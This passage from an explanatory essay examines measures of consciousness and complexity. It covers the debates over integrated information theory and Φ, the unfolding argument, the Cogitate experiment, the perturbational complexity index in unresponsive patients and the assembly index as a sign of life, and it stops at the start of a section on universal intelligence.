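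In larger machines of this kind, every group of new values depends as strongly as possible on every group of old ones. As a result, all the splits tie after the division, while their undivided totals range from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p, and the definition doesn't determine which of these is Φ. Aaronson broke the tie by making the machine calculate only half as many values and store each one twice. One type of split then has the lowest result, and

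Φ = (n/2) log₂ p,

which is half of all the information the machine can hold. He had to reduce the amount of integration to get a definite, high Φ, and he took this as a sign that the definition isn't robust. With about 10¹⁴ variables, the machine's Φ would exceed any plausible limit for the human brain. Yet all it does is evaluate a polynomial, as the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs do.

Aaronson argues that sparse wiring can also integrate information well, so Φ need not fall in a real machine made of logic gates that are each wired to only a few others. In an expander graph, each gate may have only three connections, but any group of gates connects to a larger group on the other side. He didn't calculate Φ for such a network, though he was confident that someone could build one with a provably high value. The machine can also use each output as its next input, which answers the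 objection that it has no feedback.

### Tononi accepts the verdict

Tononi replied within about a week in a 14-page essay, which Aaronson quotes and answers in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi noted that the calculation used an outdated version of Φ but did not rely on this objection. He accepted that a large expander network of XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ, would be conscious. He added that the expander wiring was unnecessary, because a flat square grid of such gates would be conscious too.

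Aaronson estimates the Φ of a grid of n gates at about √n, whereas a single line of gates has a small Φ however long it is. This is because Φ depends on the system's weakest cut, and cutting a square grid of a million gates in half severs about 1,000 connections, while cutting a line severs only one.

Tononi argued that common sense was also wrong about the Sun going round the Earth, so a theory of consciousness should be tested against facts about the brain. He also tried to make a conscious grid seem less strange by arguing that someone who stares at a blank wall experiences a great deal of structure, since each point is left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. In his view, some physical mechanism must specify these relations, and a grid has the right form to do it.

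Aaronson objected that seeing a wall is different from being one, and that a rope also has a rich left-to-right order of points, although IIT assigns almost no phi to a line of gates. Barrett and colleagues describe later work by IIT's supporters that links a chain of units with one-way connections to the feeling that time flows.

Aaronson answers the argument from Copernicus with an analogy to temperature. If a new thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, nobody would call this a discovery about heat, because part of what people mean by heat is whatever boiling water has more of than ice. Physicists could redefine temperature in terms of molecules only because the new definition agreed with the old one in such cases. Aaronson thinks a definition of consciousness must likewise classify people as conscious and a wall as not conscious.

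Adam McKenty, a reader who commented on Aaronson's post, found a weakness in the comparison. People can feel heat in many kinds of objects, but each person experiences only their own consciousness. McKenty imagines people who can feel heat only in an electric kettle. They might conclude that a frying pan can't be hot because it has no plug or switch, a rule that works for other electric kettles but not for hot objects in general. Aaronson replied that the proper comparison is between heat and the observable signs of consciousness, such as intelligence. But IIT's proponents never offered Φ as a measure of intelligence, so a grid with a high Φ and no intelligence doesn't contradict them.

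### When a strange verdict is acceptable

Scientists sometimes trust an instrument over common sense, as Sagredo did when thermometer readings of well water conflicted with how the water felt. He was right to, because thermometer readings had matched touch in the clear cases and we can explain why touch was wrong in this one.

Nobody has calculated Φ for a person awake and then under anaesthesia, so it hasn't been shown to work in clear cases, as it should be before we trust it over common sense about grids. Tononi and his supporters could still argue that common sense is wrong about grids because people judge consciousness from behaviour, and a grid shows none. That would be a reason to discount the intuition that grids are unconscious, but it isn't evidence that they are conscious.

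Tononi counts the cerebellum's apparent unimportance for consciousness as evidence for IIT. Aaronson asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum has no separate experience of its own. If common sense is enough to rule that out, it should also count against the grid. Another commenter, Matt, defended Tononi by noting that IIT is supposed to find the boundary of a conscious system. People who lose the cerebellum still report their experiences, so it evidently lies outside the boundary of the system that does the reporting. This is a fair defence of a narrow claim about where one person's consciousness is located. Comparing the cerebellum with a grid would require knowing whether a system with a low Φ has any experience, and the evidence leaves that open.

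Accepting a theory's odd result is therefore legitimate when the theory has succeeded where people can check it and its supporters judge welcome and unwelcome results by the same rule. IIT's defenders meet neither condition in the case of the grid. Grids may still have experience, but their Φ value is not a good reason to think so.

Barrett and colleagues offered a different defence in 2026. They consider a grid whose gates are all inactive. Its Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger, but its state never changes, so neither does its experience. According to IIT, this experience would be of an empty space, without the passage of time. Barrett and colleagues would replace the single Φ with several quantities. On these, the inactive grid has a high average Φ, no variation over time and a very simple structure, so they call its consciousness minimal.

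This defence answers only part of Aaronson's argument. His machine can run repeatedly, so its state keeps changing, and presumably the experience IIT assigns to it does too. IIT's proponents may also value a static experience more highly than this defence does: Albantakis and colleagues write that a system stuck in one state may be "phenomenally" quite alive and experience pure presence. More importantly, the defence implies that Φ isn't the amount of consciousness, since Φ could be enormous while consciousness is minimal. Barrett and colleagues accept this and conclude that the grids count against the usefulness of Φ but not against IIT as a whole. They may be right, but then IIT no longer provides a single number for comparing a grid with a brain.

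### Same behaviour, any value of phi

One side in the dispute about grids relies on an intuition that the other side rejects. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) tries to avoid that intuition by comparing systems that behave identically.

In a recurrent network, signals can return to the units they came from, while in a feedforward network they travel only from input to output. Tononi and Christof Koch explain in *Consciousness* why a feedforward network always has zero Φ. Outside inputs fully determine its first layer, so nothing else in the network affects that layer, and it can't belong to an integrated whole. The same is then true of the second layer and each layer after it.

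Unfolding a recurrent network in time gives a feedforward copy of it. For example, a single recurrent unit can track whether the number of 1s so far in a stream of 0s and 1s is odd by combining each new input with its own previous state. A chain of three units can do the same for three inputs. The first unit passes on the first input, the second combines this with the second input, and the third combines the result with the third input. No unit in the chain affects an earlier one. A thousand inputs would take about a thousand units instead of one.

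Doerig and colleagues state their argument in four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in the case of consciousness rest on people's reports.
2. For every recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't take brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the start, because how the two are related is what they want to find out.

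If IIT's supporters accept that the feedforward copy is conscious, their theory is false, because the copy's Φ is zero. If they deny it, they have no experiment to support them, because the copy gives the same answers as the original in every test. Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the part of a brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant sends the rest of the brain the same signals as before, so the patient still describes the sound of rain in the same words.

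The argument also works in the other direction. The polynomial calculation in Aaronson's machine is reversible, so an engineer could insert it into any feedforward network and add a second component that undoes it. The network's behaviour stays the same, and its Φ can be as high as the engineer likes. Doerig and colleagues apply the same method to the content of experience. For example, a system could report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it was smelling ham.

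Doerig and colleagues explain how measures inspired by Φ could do well in human patients even if Φ is so independent of behaviour. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on little energy, and recurrent wiring usually does more with fewer neurons. Integration might therefore rise and fall with consciousness in humans because efficient processing needs it. The correlation would be real in brains, but we couldn't assume that it holds in a machine built under other constraints.

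### Replies to the unfolding argument

IIT's proponents accept the second premise. Albantakis and colleagues state that an unconscious system could carry out any behaviour of a conscious one, and that digital computers might one day do everything people do while experiencing nothing, or nothing like what people experience. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* instead questions the equivalence, noting that a feedforward copy of a human brain might need more than astronomical resources and that such copies tend to diverge from the original when someone interferes with them. Doerig and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Their argument needs only a copy of the smallest part of the brain that matters, and they treat electrode stimulation as another input the copy must match.

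Damage is harder to treat as an input. If someone cuts the loop in the unit that tracks odd and even, the unit forgets everything before the latest input, at every step. No single cut in the three-unit chain has that effect. Cutting a connection can therefore distinguish the two systems, but everyone already agreed that they differ inside. The experiment provides no evidence about which of them, if either, is conscious.

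*Time consciousness* traces the problem to the assumption that a system receives an input at one moment and gives an output at a later one, and that nothing in between matters. IIT's proponents can't easily use this reply, because version 4.0 also describes systems that change in discrete steps.

A more promising argument concerns what researchers may count as evidence. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a reply by defenders of IIT, who think researchers can fairly use what they know about the inside of a human when comparing a person with an unfamiliar machine. They think Doerig and colleagues assumed from the start that only behaviour and function matter. *When philosophical nuance matters* makes the related point that IIT is close to functionalism, because it allows consciousness in non-biological systems with the right abstract structure, but defines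 function in more detail than inputs and outputs.

This challenges the fourth premise. Researchers could start with people's reports, learn which kinds of brain activity accompany them, and then use that activity as evidence when reports are missing. This method makes it possible to test IIT in humans. It helps less with a feedforward machine, because nobody has checked what the machine's internal activity means against reports that everyone trusts.

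Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, challenge IIT's starting points. If reports can stay the same while experience changes or vanishes, reports about experience are unreliable, yet IIT bases its list of the properties that every experience has on them. A proponent could answer that each person knows these properties directly, without relying on reports, but a theorist's feedforward copy would have written the same list with the same confidence.

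### Formal versions

Kleiner and Hoel generalise the problem in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). Testing a theory of consciousness means comparing the experience it predicts from what is going on inside a system with the experience the system reports. If the theory predicts that someone is seeing a cat and they report a dog, that counts against the theory. Unfolding is one way to change the prediction without changing the report. The problem could also affect theories that Doerig and colleagues thought were safe. For example, some theories require a system to broadcast information internally, but a giant table listing an answer for every possible history of questions could give the same reports as a person without broadcasting anything.

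*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) proposes that any measure of consciousness should give the same value to two systems that pass through the same pattern of states and differ only in how the states are labelled.

Φ fails this condition even for a counter that uses two binary units to count to four and start again, because its score depends on how the four positions are encoded. If they are encoded as 00, 01, 11 and 10, the first unit copies the second, and the second takes the opposite of the first. Influence runs both ways, and the pair scores 2 bits, like the units in the earlier example that copied each other. If the positions are encoded as 00, 01, 10 and 11, the second unit flips at each step, whatever the first is doing. Influence then runs only one way, and the pair scores 0.

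An IIT proponent would reject the condition, because the theory is about how units affect one another, which differs between the counters. Regnault's similar test compared thermometers made with different glass, which everyone agreed should make no difference to the temperature. People don't agree on whether wiring should make a difference to consciousness, so this test can't settle the matter.

### The open letter and the charge of pseudoscience

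The argument about testability became public in 2023. According to Zimmer (2025) in *The New York Times*, it began with a large experiment on IIT and a rival theory, whose results the researchers presented in June. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory, reviewed the study for *Nature* and doubted that it meaningfully tested either theory. In September, Lau and others published an open letter with 124 signatories. They called IIT pseudoscience and objected that the experiment hadn't tested the theory's fundamental claims.

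Members of the group explain their reasons more fully in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, *Nature Neuroscience*, 2025). They separate IIT's core claims from research that the theory only inspired, such as studies of how complex brain activity is during sleep and wakefulness. They consider this research scientific but deny that it tests those claims. In their view, nobody could calculate Φ for a brain even in principle. They see no difference between ascribing consciousness to an inactive grid and ascribing a soul to it, because the grid's supposed consciousness has no observable effects. They also worry that an untested equation could influence decisions about unresponsive patients, abortion or the treatment of AI systems.

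A quantity that is impossible to calculate may still be testable. Thomson and Joule connected absolute temperature to real thermometers although nobody can build a perfect heat engine, and IIT's proponents need a comparable way to connect Φ to something measurable. A direct test would also need a system whose Φ someone can calculate and whose consciousness is known independently. Small logic circuits meet the first condition and awake people meet the second, but no known system meets both. Aaronson (2019) notes in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* that there is no independent consciousness-meter for calibrating the predictions. This is a good reason not to rely on Φ for a decision about a machine, but the problem affects every theory that extends to unfamiliar systems, so it is weak grounds for calling IIT in particular pseudoscience.

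In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues reject the charge. They say IIT accounts for subjective experience in objective, testable terms and rests on decades of mathematical and experimental work. In their view, the attack reveals a crisis in the dominant approach, which explains consciousness by the computations a system performs. Zimmer quotes their remark that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact". *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (Gomez-Marin and Seth, 2025) critically examines the accusation and looks for lessons the field could draw from the clash.

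### The Cogitate experiment

The experiment that prompted the letter was published in *Nature* in April 2025. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. IIT's rival was global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely. IIT's supporters expect the maximum of Φ to lie towards the back of the cortex.

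Teams with no stake in either theory tested 256 people. They scanned 120 with functional MRI, which follows blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic field. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone watched a series of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each in one of three orientations and for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block, participants looked out for particular targets, so only some categories mattered to the task. This allowed the researchers to separate seeing an image from doing a task with it.

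| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | Best at the back; adding the front doesn't help | At the front as well | Category at both; orientation clearly only at the back; adding the front didn't help |
| How does activity last? | At the back, for as long as the image is visible | Bursts at the front when the image appears and disappears | Lasting activity at some sites at the back; no predicted burst at the front when the image disappeared |
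| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | Front and back, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; the planned measure supported neither theory |

Ferrante and colleagues regard the missing synchrony as the most direct challenge to IIT, whose proponents hold that a network's activity and connectivity both specify the experience. The evidence is limited, because only 12 electrodes lay in the early visual areas covered by the prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. IIT did meet the agreed standard for lasting activity, but only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked how long the image stayed on the screen. Information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, although people could still see which way it was turned.

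The workspace theory did no better, since none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the pair of bursts it predicted. An equipment problem is unlikely to explain this, because the front of the brain responded strongly when the same images appeared. However, an exploratory analysis using a second measure of connectivity did show brief links between the front and back of the brain that fitted the theory.

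None of these tests involved a value of Φ. Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested proposals about where and how the brain implements it. They acknowledge that theorists could respond to a bad result by changing the proposed brain regions and keeping the core. The participants were awake and could see the images clearly, so the experiment compared what people were conscious of, not how conscious they were. Even a complete success for IIT would have left open whether Φ is the right formula and whether it applies to a grid or a computer.

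Joel Snyder, one of IIT's critics, told Zimmer that other theories could have produced the same predictions. The paper acknowledges this for several of the predictions. The prediction about synchrony at the back of the brain is more distinctive of IIT, so its failure is more informative than the successes. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that when theories share a prediction about a brain region, recording from that region can't tell them apart. Anil Seth praised the study for exposing shortcomings in both theories and hoped it would change the minds of people other than the theorists.

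*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a related collaboration's planned experiments on monkeys and mice. Tononi, Koch and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache are co-authors. Animal experiments can provide the single-neuron recordings that the human study lacked, but researchers will have to infer what the animals experience from their behaviour, because animals can't give spoken reports.

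## Complexity scores with a cut-off: brain responses and molecules

Nobody has computed Φ for a brain, but anyone with a recording of brain activity can measure how much a compression program shrinks it. Several complexity scores use this idea or a similar one. Researchers have set cut-offs for two of them, using cases they already understood. One is the perturbational complexity index, which doctors are trying out on unresponsive patients. The other is the assembly index, which some chemists want to use to look for life on other planets.

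### Counting the pieces of a string

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A program that prints a million zeros can be very short, because it only needs an instruction to print 0 a million times. A program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be much shorter than the list of results.

No general method can find the shortest program for every string, so researchers use compression methods instead. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv devised the best-known family of these in the 1970s. One version reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces. Each piece is the shortest sequence that does not also occur starting from an earlier point in the string. The score is the number of pieces.

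| Kind of string | Digits | Pieces | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | 0000000000000000 | 0 · 000000000000000 | 2 |
| Patterned | 0110011001100110 | 0 · 1 · 10 · 011001100110 | 4 |
| Random | 1101000101110010 | 1 · 10 · 100 · 0101 · 1100 · 10 | 6 |

In the string of zeros, every digit after the first copies the one before it, so those digits form a single piece. The patterned string takes four pieces because 0110 has to appear once before the rest can copy it. Neither score would change if these two strings went on for a million digits, but the score for coin tosses would keep rising.

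The method detects repeated sequences but misses other kinds of rule. For example, one rule starts with 0 and four times adds a copy of everything written so far with the 0s and 1s swapped, which gives 01, 0110, 01101001 and finally 0110100110010110. The rule is short, yet the method cuts the final string into seven pieces, one more than the random string. The length of a compressed file plus the program that unpacks it is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity. Because nobody knows how far below that limit the true value lies, compression is a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity and not an approximation of it.

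### Why noise scores highest

Even an exact value for Kolmogorov complexity would be a poor measure of organisation, because random strings have the highest values. Shuffling the letters of a novel makes it harder to compress and so raises its complexity. When the complexity of a brain recording goes up, the cause may be richer brain activity or added noise, such as from a loose electrode.

A score for organisation therefore needs a way to exclude noise. The perturbational complexity index does this by counting only brain responses that recur across many pulses, and the assembly index by counting only molecules found in many identical copies.

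### A pulse and its echo

In *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, Casali and colleagues (2013) introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI) for people who can't respond to questions or commands. Like Φ, PCI is based on the idea that a conscious brain's activity is both integrated and varied.

A coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse into the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the electrical response (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). Researchers repeat this around 200 times and average the recordings. Activity unrelated to the pulse differs each time, so averaging mostly cancels it out.

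A model of the head then estimates which places in the cortex produced the signals. For each place and each moment in the first 300 milliseconds, a statistical test compares the activity with its level before the pulse. The researchers write 1 if the pulse had a significant effect and 0 if it didn't, which gives a grid with places as rows and moments as columns. They count the Lempel-Ziv pieces in this grid and adjust the count:

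PCI = c × log₂ L / (L × H).

Here c is the number of pieces and L is the number of cells in the grid. H depends on p, the share of cells that contain a 1:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

H is 1 if half the cells are active and about 0.47 if a tenth of them are. Dividing by H prevents a grid from scoring low just because few of its cells are active. PCI is close to 0 for a completely regular response and close to 1 for a large grid filled at random.

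One volunteer's results show how a score can be low for two different reasons. When the volunteer was awake, a pulse produced a PCI of 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse caused only a short response near the coil, and the PCI was 0.21. A stronger pulse during sleep set off a wave across much of the brain, but the regions involved all responded in nearly the same way. The resulting grid of responses was large but repetitive, so it compressed well, and the PCI was 0.23.

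Casali and colleagues tested 32 healthy people and 20 patients with brain injuries. Patients in a vegetative state open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Minimally conscious patients show small, inconsistent signs of purposeful behaviour. Locked-in patients are aware but almost completely paralysed.

| State | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Healthy, light sedation | 6 | 0.34 to 0.42 |
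| Healthy, deep sleep or anaesthesia | 24 | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Locked-in | 2 | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Recovered from a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Minimally conscious | 6 | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19 to 0.31 |

The study also included something like Regnault's test of thermometers, in which he changed details that should not affect the reading. In awake people, PCI did not change significantly with the strength of the pulse, the part of the cortex it reached, or whether their eyes were open. Sleep and three anaesthetics that work in different ways all produced similarly low scores. This is good evidence that, in healthy human brains, PCI tracks something these ways of losing consciousness have in common.

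### Where the cut-off came from

The ranges for healthy people left a gap between 0.31 and 0.44, and some patients had scores inside it. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, looked for the best cut-off using 102 healthy people and 48 people with brain injuries, all of whom could say whether they had been conscious. Some reported while awake and others after waking. The conscious group included people who had been dreaming or under ketamine, an anaesthetic that can leave people unresponsive while they have vivid experiences. Anyone who woke from deep sleep or another anaesthetic with nothing to report counted as unconscious.

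A cut-off of 0.31 separated the two groups without error. The researchers chose it using this same calibration population, so the result doesn't tell us the error rate for new people. They then applied the cut-off to 81 patients who couldn't communicate, using each patient's highest score from several places on the cortex. Of the 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 scored above it, a sensitivity of 94.7 per cent.

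Of the 43 patients in a vegetative state, 13 had no measurable response to the pulse, 21 had a low score and 9 scored above the cut-off. If the bedside diagnosis was right for all 43, these nine are false positives and the specificity is 79 per cent. Casarotto and colleagues suggest instead that the nine may have a capacity for consciousness that they can't express. They were more likely than the others to recover consciousness later. This supports the suggestion, but a healthier brain could also produce both a high score and a later recovery in a patient who wasn't conscious on the day of the test. Nobody knows for certain whether these patients were conscious, so we can't tell from their scores whether the test was right.

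Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, repeated the test on new patients in Moscow with the same cut-off and equipment. Two members of the original team took part, so the research group was not fully separate. The two people who analysed the recordings did not know the diagnoses. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above 0.31, as did 4 of 11 patients in a vegetative state. The researchers followed up three of the four high-scoring vegetative patients after six months. One had become minimally conscious and the other two hadn't improved.

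### Clinical results from 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work uses a faster version called PCI-ST, which counts the shifts between states in the brain's response and doesn't need a model of where the signals came from. Its scores run into the tens, so the cut-off of 0.31 doesn't apply. PCI-ST detects about 92 per cent of minimally conscious patients, according to an international expert review, *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026).

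PCI may be most useful when other tests fail. Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues (2026), in *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit*, describe a patient with a recent brain injury who appeared to be in a vegetative state, even after doctors combined several kinds of test, but whose brain's response to magnetic pulses showed signs of consciousness. Doctors can therefore carry out the procedure in intensive care, but one patient is too few to tell how often its results are correct in that setting.

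A larger study in several hospitals aims to use PCI to detect 95 per cent of conscious patients, according to its registry entry on MedPath. The researchers will use a combination of other tests to determine who counts as conscious, so the study can show which of those patients PCI misses. But if PCI flags a patient as conscious and all the other tests don't, as in the case that Fecchio and colleagues describe, the researchers would have to wait and see whether the patient recovers.

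It is also unclear how much a higher score means among people above the cut-off. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Parietal rTMS Induced Changes in Cortical Excitability*, treated ten minimally conscious patients with a course of magnetic stimulation. The patients' PCI-ST scores correlated with their scores on a standard behavioural scale both before and after treatment. By contrast, Sinitsyn and colleagues found no significant difference in PCI between minimally conscious patients with signs of language and those without. Both studies were small, so neither result is strong evidence about whether PCI measures degrees of consciousness.

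People who are clearly conscious can also have low scores. Hagan, Buss and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alzheimer's disease with the TMS-EEG perturbation complexity index*, compared 28 people with early Alzheimer's disease and 27 healthy older adults. The average PCI-ST was 20.1 in the people with Alzheimer's and 28.2 in the healthy adults. Petrova (2026), in *Alzheimer's patients show reduced neural integration during brain stimulation*, reports that 70 per cent of the patients and 29 per cent of the healthy volunteers fell below the usual threshold for consciousness. All of them were awake and well enough to take a test of memory and thinking.

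Ageing and disease may reduce the complexity of the brain's response without removing consciousness. The brain-injured patients in the first tests of PCI-ST included nobody with a history of neurodegenerative disease, so there was no evidence to support the cut-off in people with Alzheimer's. Technique may also affect the scores. Ziemann and colleagues warn that drowsiness can produce low scores even in healthy people, and that the pulse has to cause a strong initial response for the result to be reliable. Awake people in the original PCI-ST study averaged about 48, compared with 28.2 for the healthy group here. That study included people up to the age of 80, so age alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Whatever the cause, a doctor who relied on the old threshold would have misclassified more than a quarter of the healthy volunteers.

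The scores also fall in conditions other than unconsciousness. Ziemann and colleagues describe a study of 33 stroke patients, 14 of whom developed delirium, a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness. A randomly chosen patient with delirium would have a lower PCI-ST score than one without it about 94 per cent of the time. The score could therefore help predict delirium, but it also means that a low score has several possible explanations, and doctors need other information to choose between them.

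### From brains to chips

Suppose an engineer adapts PCI to a computer chip and gets a score of 0.5. In a person, that score would be strong evidence of consciousness, because every awake, healthy volunteer in the 2013 study scored between 0.44 and 0.67 and nobody in deep sleep or under anaesthesia scored above 0.31. The chip belongs to neither group, so it might score 0.5 without being conscious.

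Researchers set the cut-off where the scores of conscious and unconscious people separated. No theory predicted 0.31, so no theory can give the corresponding number for a chip. PCI also seems to fall in human brains for a biological reason. Ziemann and colleagues report that in patients in a vegetative state, as in sleep, the cortex often goes quiet for a period after a pulse, which interrupts the chain of effects and is associated with a lower PCI. A chip has no such periods, so its score could stay high for reasons that have nothing to do with consciousness.

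Engineers design encryption circuits, for example, so that changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output, with no recognisable pattern. If someone flipped a bit, ran the circuit and wrote 1 wherever a bit differed from its value in an undisturbed run, the grid would look random and score close to 1, higher than any awake person in the table. Averaging over many pulses keeps noise out of the brain's score because noise differs each time. It wouldn't lower the circuit's score, because a digital circuit that starts in the same state gives exactly the same response.

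The engineer would also have to decide which components to include. Adding idle memory adds rows of zeros, which compress to almost nothing. If a tenth of a large grid belongs to the cipher and the rest is idle, the formula gives a score of about 0.1 / 0.29 = 0.35. If only a twentieth belongs to the cipher, the score is about 0.05 / 0.17 = 0.30. Including more idle memory has moved the score below the human cut-off, although the circuit is still doing the same calculation.

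*Thermodynamics of consciousness* treats the variant of PCI that researchers often use for animals as an extension of the original index. They calculate it from electrodes inside the brain and from the firing of groups of neurons. This variant may well distinguish a waking rat from an anaesthetised one, but it would need its own cut-off, because a change in the electrodes and signals can change the scores.

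For unresponsive patients, researchers can at least check the scores against later recovery. Bayne and colleagues consider this a reasonable standard, but say it is much less clear what outcome to check for in an infant, an animal or an AI system. A better theory might help in those cases if it explained why a complex response goes with consciousness and also applied to chips. Researchers can't use the present results to choose such a theory because, as Barrett and colleagues note, the results fit weaker versions of IIT as well as the strong one, and arguably fit global neuronal workspace theory too.

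### Joining steps and products of life

The assembly index has a similar history, with molecules in place of brains. It is the smallest number of joining steps that can produce an object from basic parts, when anything already made is available for reuse. Take the word BANANA, with single letters as the parts:

1. N + A = NA
2. NA + NA = NANA
3. B + A = BA
4. BA + NANA = BANANA

This takes four steps. Adding one letter at a time, without reusing anything, takes five.

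For molecules, the basic parts are usually chemical bonds. Like Kolmogorov complexity, the assembly index alone is high for random noise, because a long random string has few repeated parts to reuse. A complicated molecule could also form once by accident. According to assembly theory, many identical copies of such a molecule are very unlikely to form without a process that selects it and makes it repeatedly, as living things do. The theory therefore combines the index with the number of copies.

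In 2021 the chemists Stuart Marshall, Leroy Cronin and their colleagues tested this idea. They put about 100 molecules through a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules apart and weighs the fragments. Molecules with a higher index broke into more kinds of fragments, so the team could estimate an unknown molecule's index from its fragments. They then examined samples from living things, meteorites and simple chemical mixtures, including some whose origin they didn't know in advance.

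*Assembly Spaces* (2026) summarises the result by saying that every molecule with an index above 15 and more than 10,000 copies came from a living source. It adds that chemists can also determine the index using infrared light or magnetic resonance. As with temperature, agreement between the methods would make an error in the measured index less likely, but it wouldn't show that the threshold separates life from everything else.

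The threshold of 15 was calibrated on a small set of samples for the use its supporters have in mind. All the living samples came from Earth, where organisms share much of their chemistry. Life elsewhere might rely on simpler molecules and score below 15. The non-living samples covered only a little of what chemistry can produce without life, so untested non-living materials might score above 15.

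### Minerals above the threshold

Robert Hazen and colleagues argued in 2024 that such materials already exist. They calculated the index for clusters of metal and oxygen atoms that form in water before certain minerals crystallise. The values reached 21 for clusters found in the rare minerals ewingite and ilmajokite. These clusters can form without any organism, so an index above 15 would not be a sure sign of life.

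Supporters of assembly theory can reply that the threshold applies to molecules that an instrument has detected in large numbers, while Hazen and colleagues calculated their values from known structures. This reply would be stronger if the clusters fell apart outside the crystal or occurred only in tiny amounts. But a crystal contains enormous numbers of repeated units, so a shortage of copies is not an obvious defense. Measuring the clusters in solution would be a fair test.

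Another response would be to restrict the threshold to carbon-based molecules like those in the original samples. A score above 15 could still be a useful sign of life in a meteorite or on a planet with similar chemistry. But this would mean giving up the claim that 15 marks the limit of lifeless chemistry in general.

### Whether the index is just compression

Other critics accept that the index can separate the samples but deny that it is new. Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Salient Limitations of the Methods of Assembly Theory* that popular compression programs already find parts to reuse. They say that earlier researchers had used such methods to separate living from non-living compounds, and that the assembly index offers no substantial improvement.

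*Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) reports that simple compression measures performed much like the assembly index on 18 compounds from the original study for which data were available. The paper criticises the original team for not comparing their index with any other measure of the same type. The criticism is reasonable, but 18 compounds are too few to establish that the measures would perform equally well on samples from another planet.

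Supporters of the theory replied with examples meant to show that their index differs from LZW, a widely used compression method in the Lempel-Ziv family. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy* (2024) answers that the index and LZW had a correlation of 0.874 on molecules. It also cites a proof that the index is equivalent to a Lempel-Ziv scheme and can do no better than Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable symbols are.

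The two sides partly disagree about what "equivalent" means. A string of 1,024 zeros has an assembly index of 10, because each step can at most double the length. The method from the start of this section splits the same string into only two pieces. BANANA has an index of 4 and splits into four pieces, B · A · N · ANA. The zeros are more complex than BANANA by one measure and less complex by the other, so the two measures are not the same quantity. They could still be similar enough on real molecules that the choice between them makes no practical difference to a chemist. A correlation of 0.874 means that they share about three quarters of their variation. Larger tests with both measures are needed to find out whether the remaining quarter helps to identify life.

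If ordinary compression worked equally well, chemists could still use the 2021 results to look for life, but the theory's explanation of those results would be weaker. Supporters interpret the assembly index as a measure of how much selection an object required, and a measure with no such interpretation would identify the same samples. The minerals are a more direct problem for the threshold because they concern whether it classifies samples correctly.

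The index has another limit, which comes from its definition and doesn't depend on either dispute. *Assembly Spaces* defines an object's index within the "assembly space of its substrate", meaning the available parts and the ways of joining them. If the basic parts of BANANA are the syllables BA and NA instead of letters, its index drops from 4 to 2. A molecule and a text can both have an index of 15, but the steps counted join chemical structures in the molecule and strings of letters in the text, and the definition doesn't make these two kinds of step equal.

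## Universal intelligence and its dependence on a reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity, like the assembly index, depends on a choice made beforehand, in this case the choice of reference machine, the computer on which theorists count program lengths. The same string can need a short program in one programming language and a longer one in another. The choice makes little difference to the complexity of a long string, but it greatly affects the results of the best-known formula for intelligence.

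In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed that formula as a measure for people, animals, robots and computer programs. An IQ score would not work for all of these, because it only compares a person with other people. Legg and Hutter condensed dozens of earlier definitions into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

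### The formula

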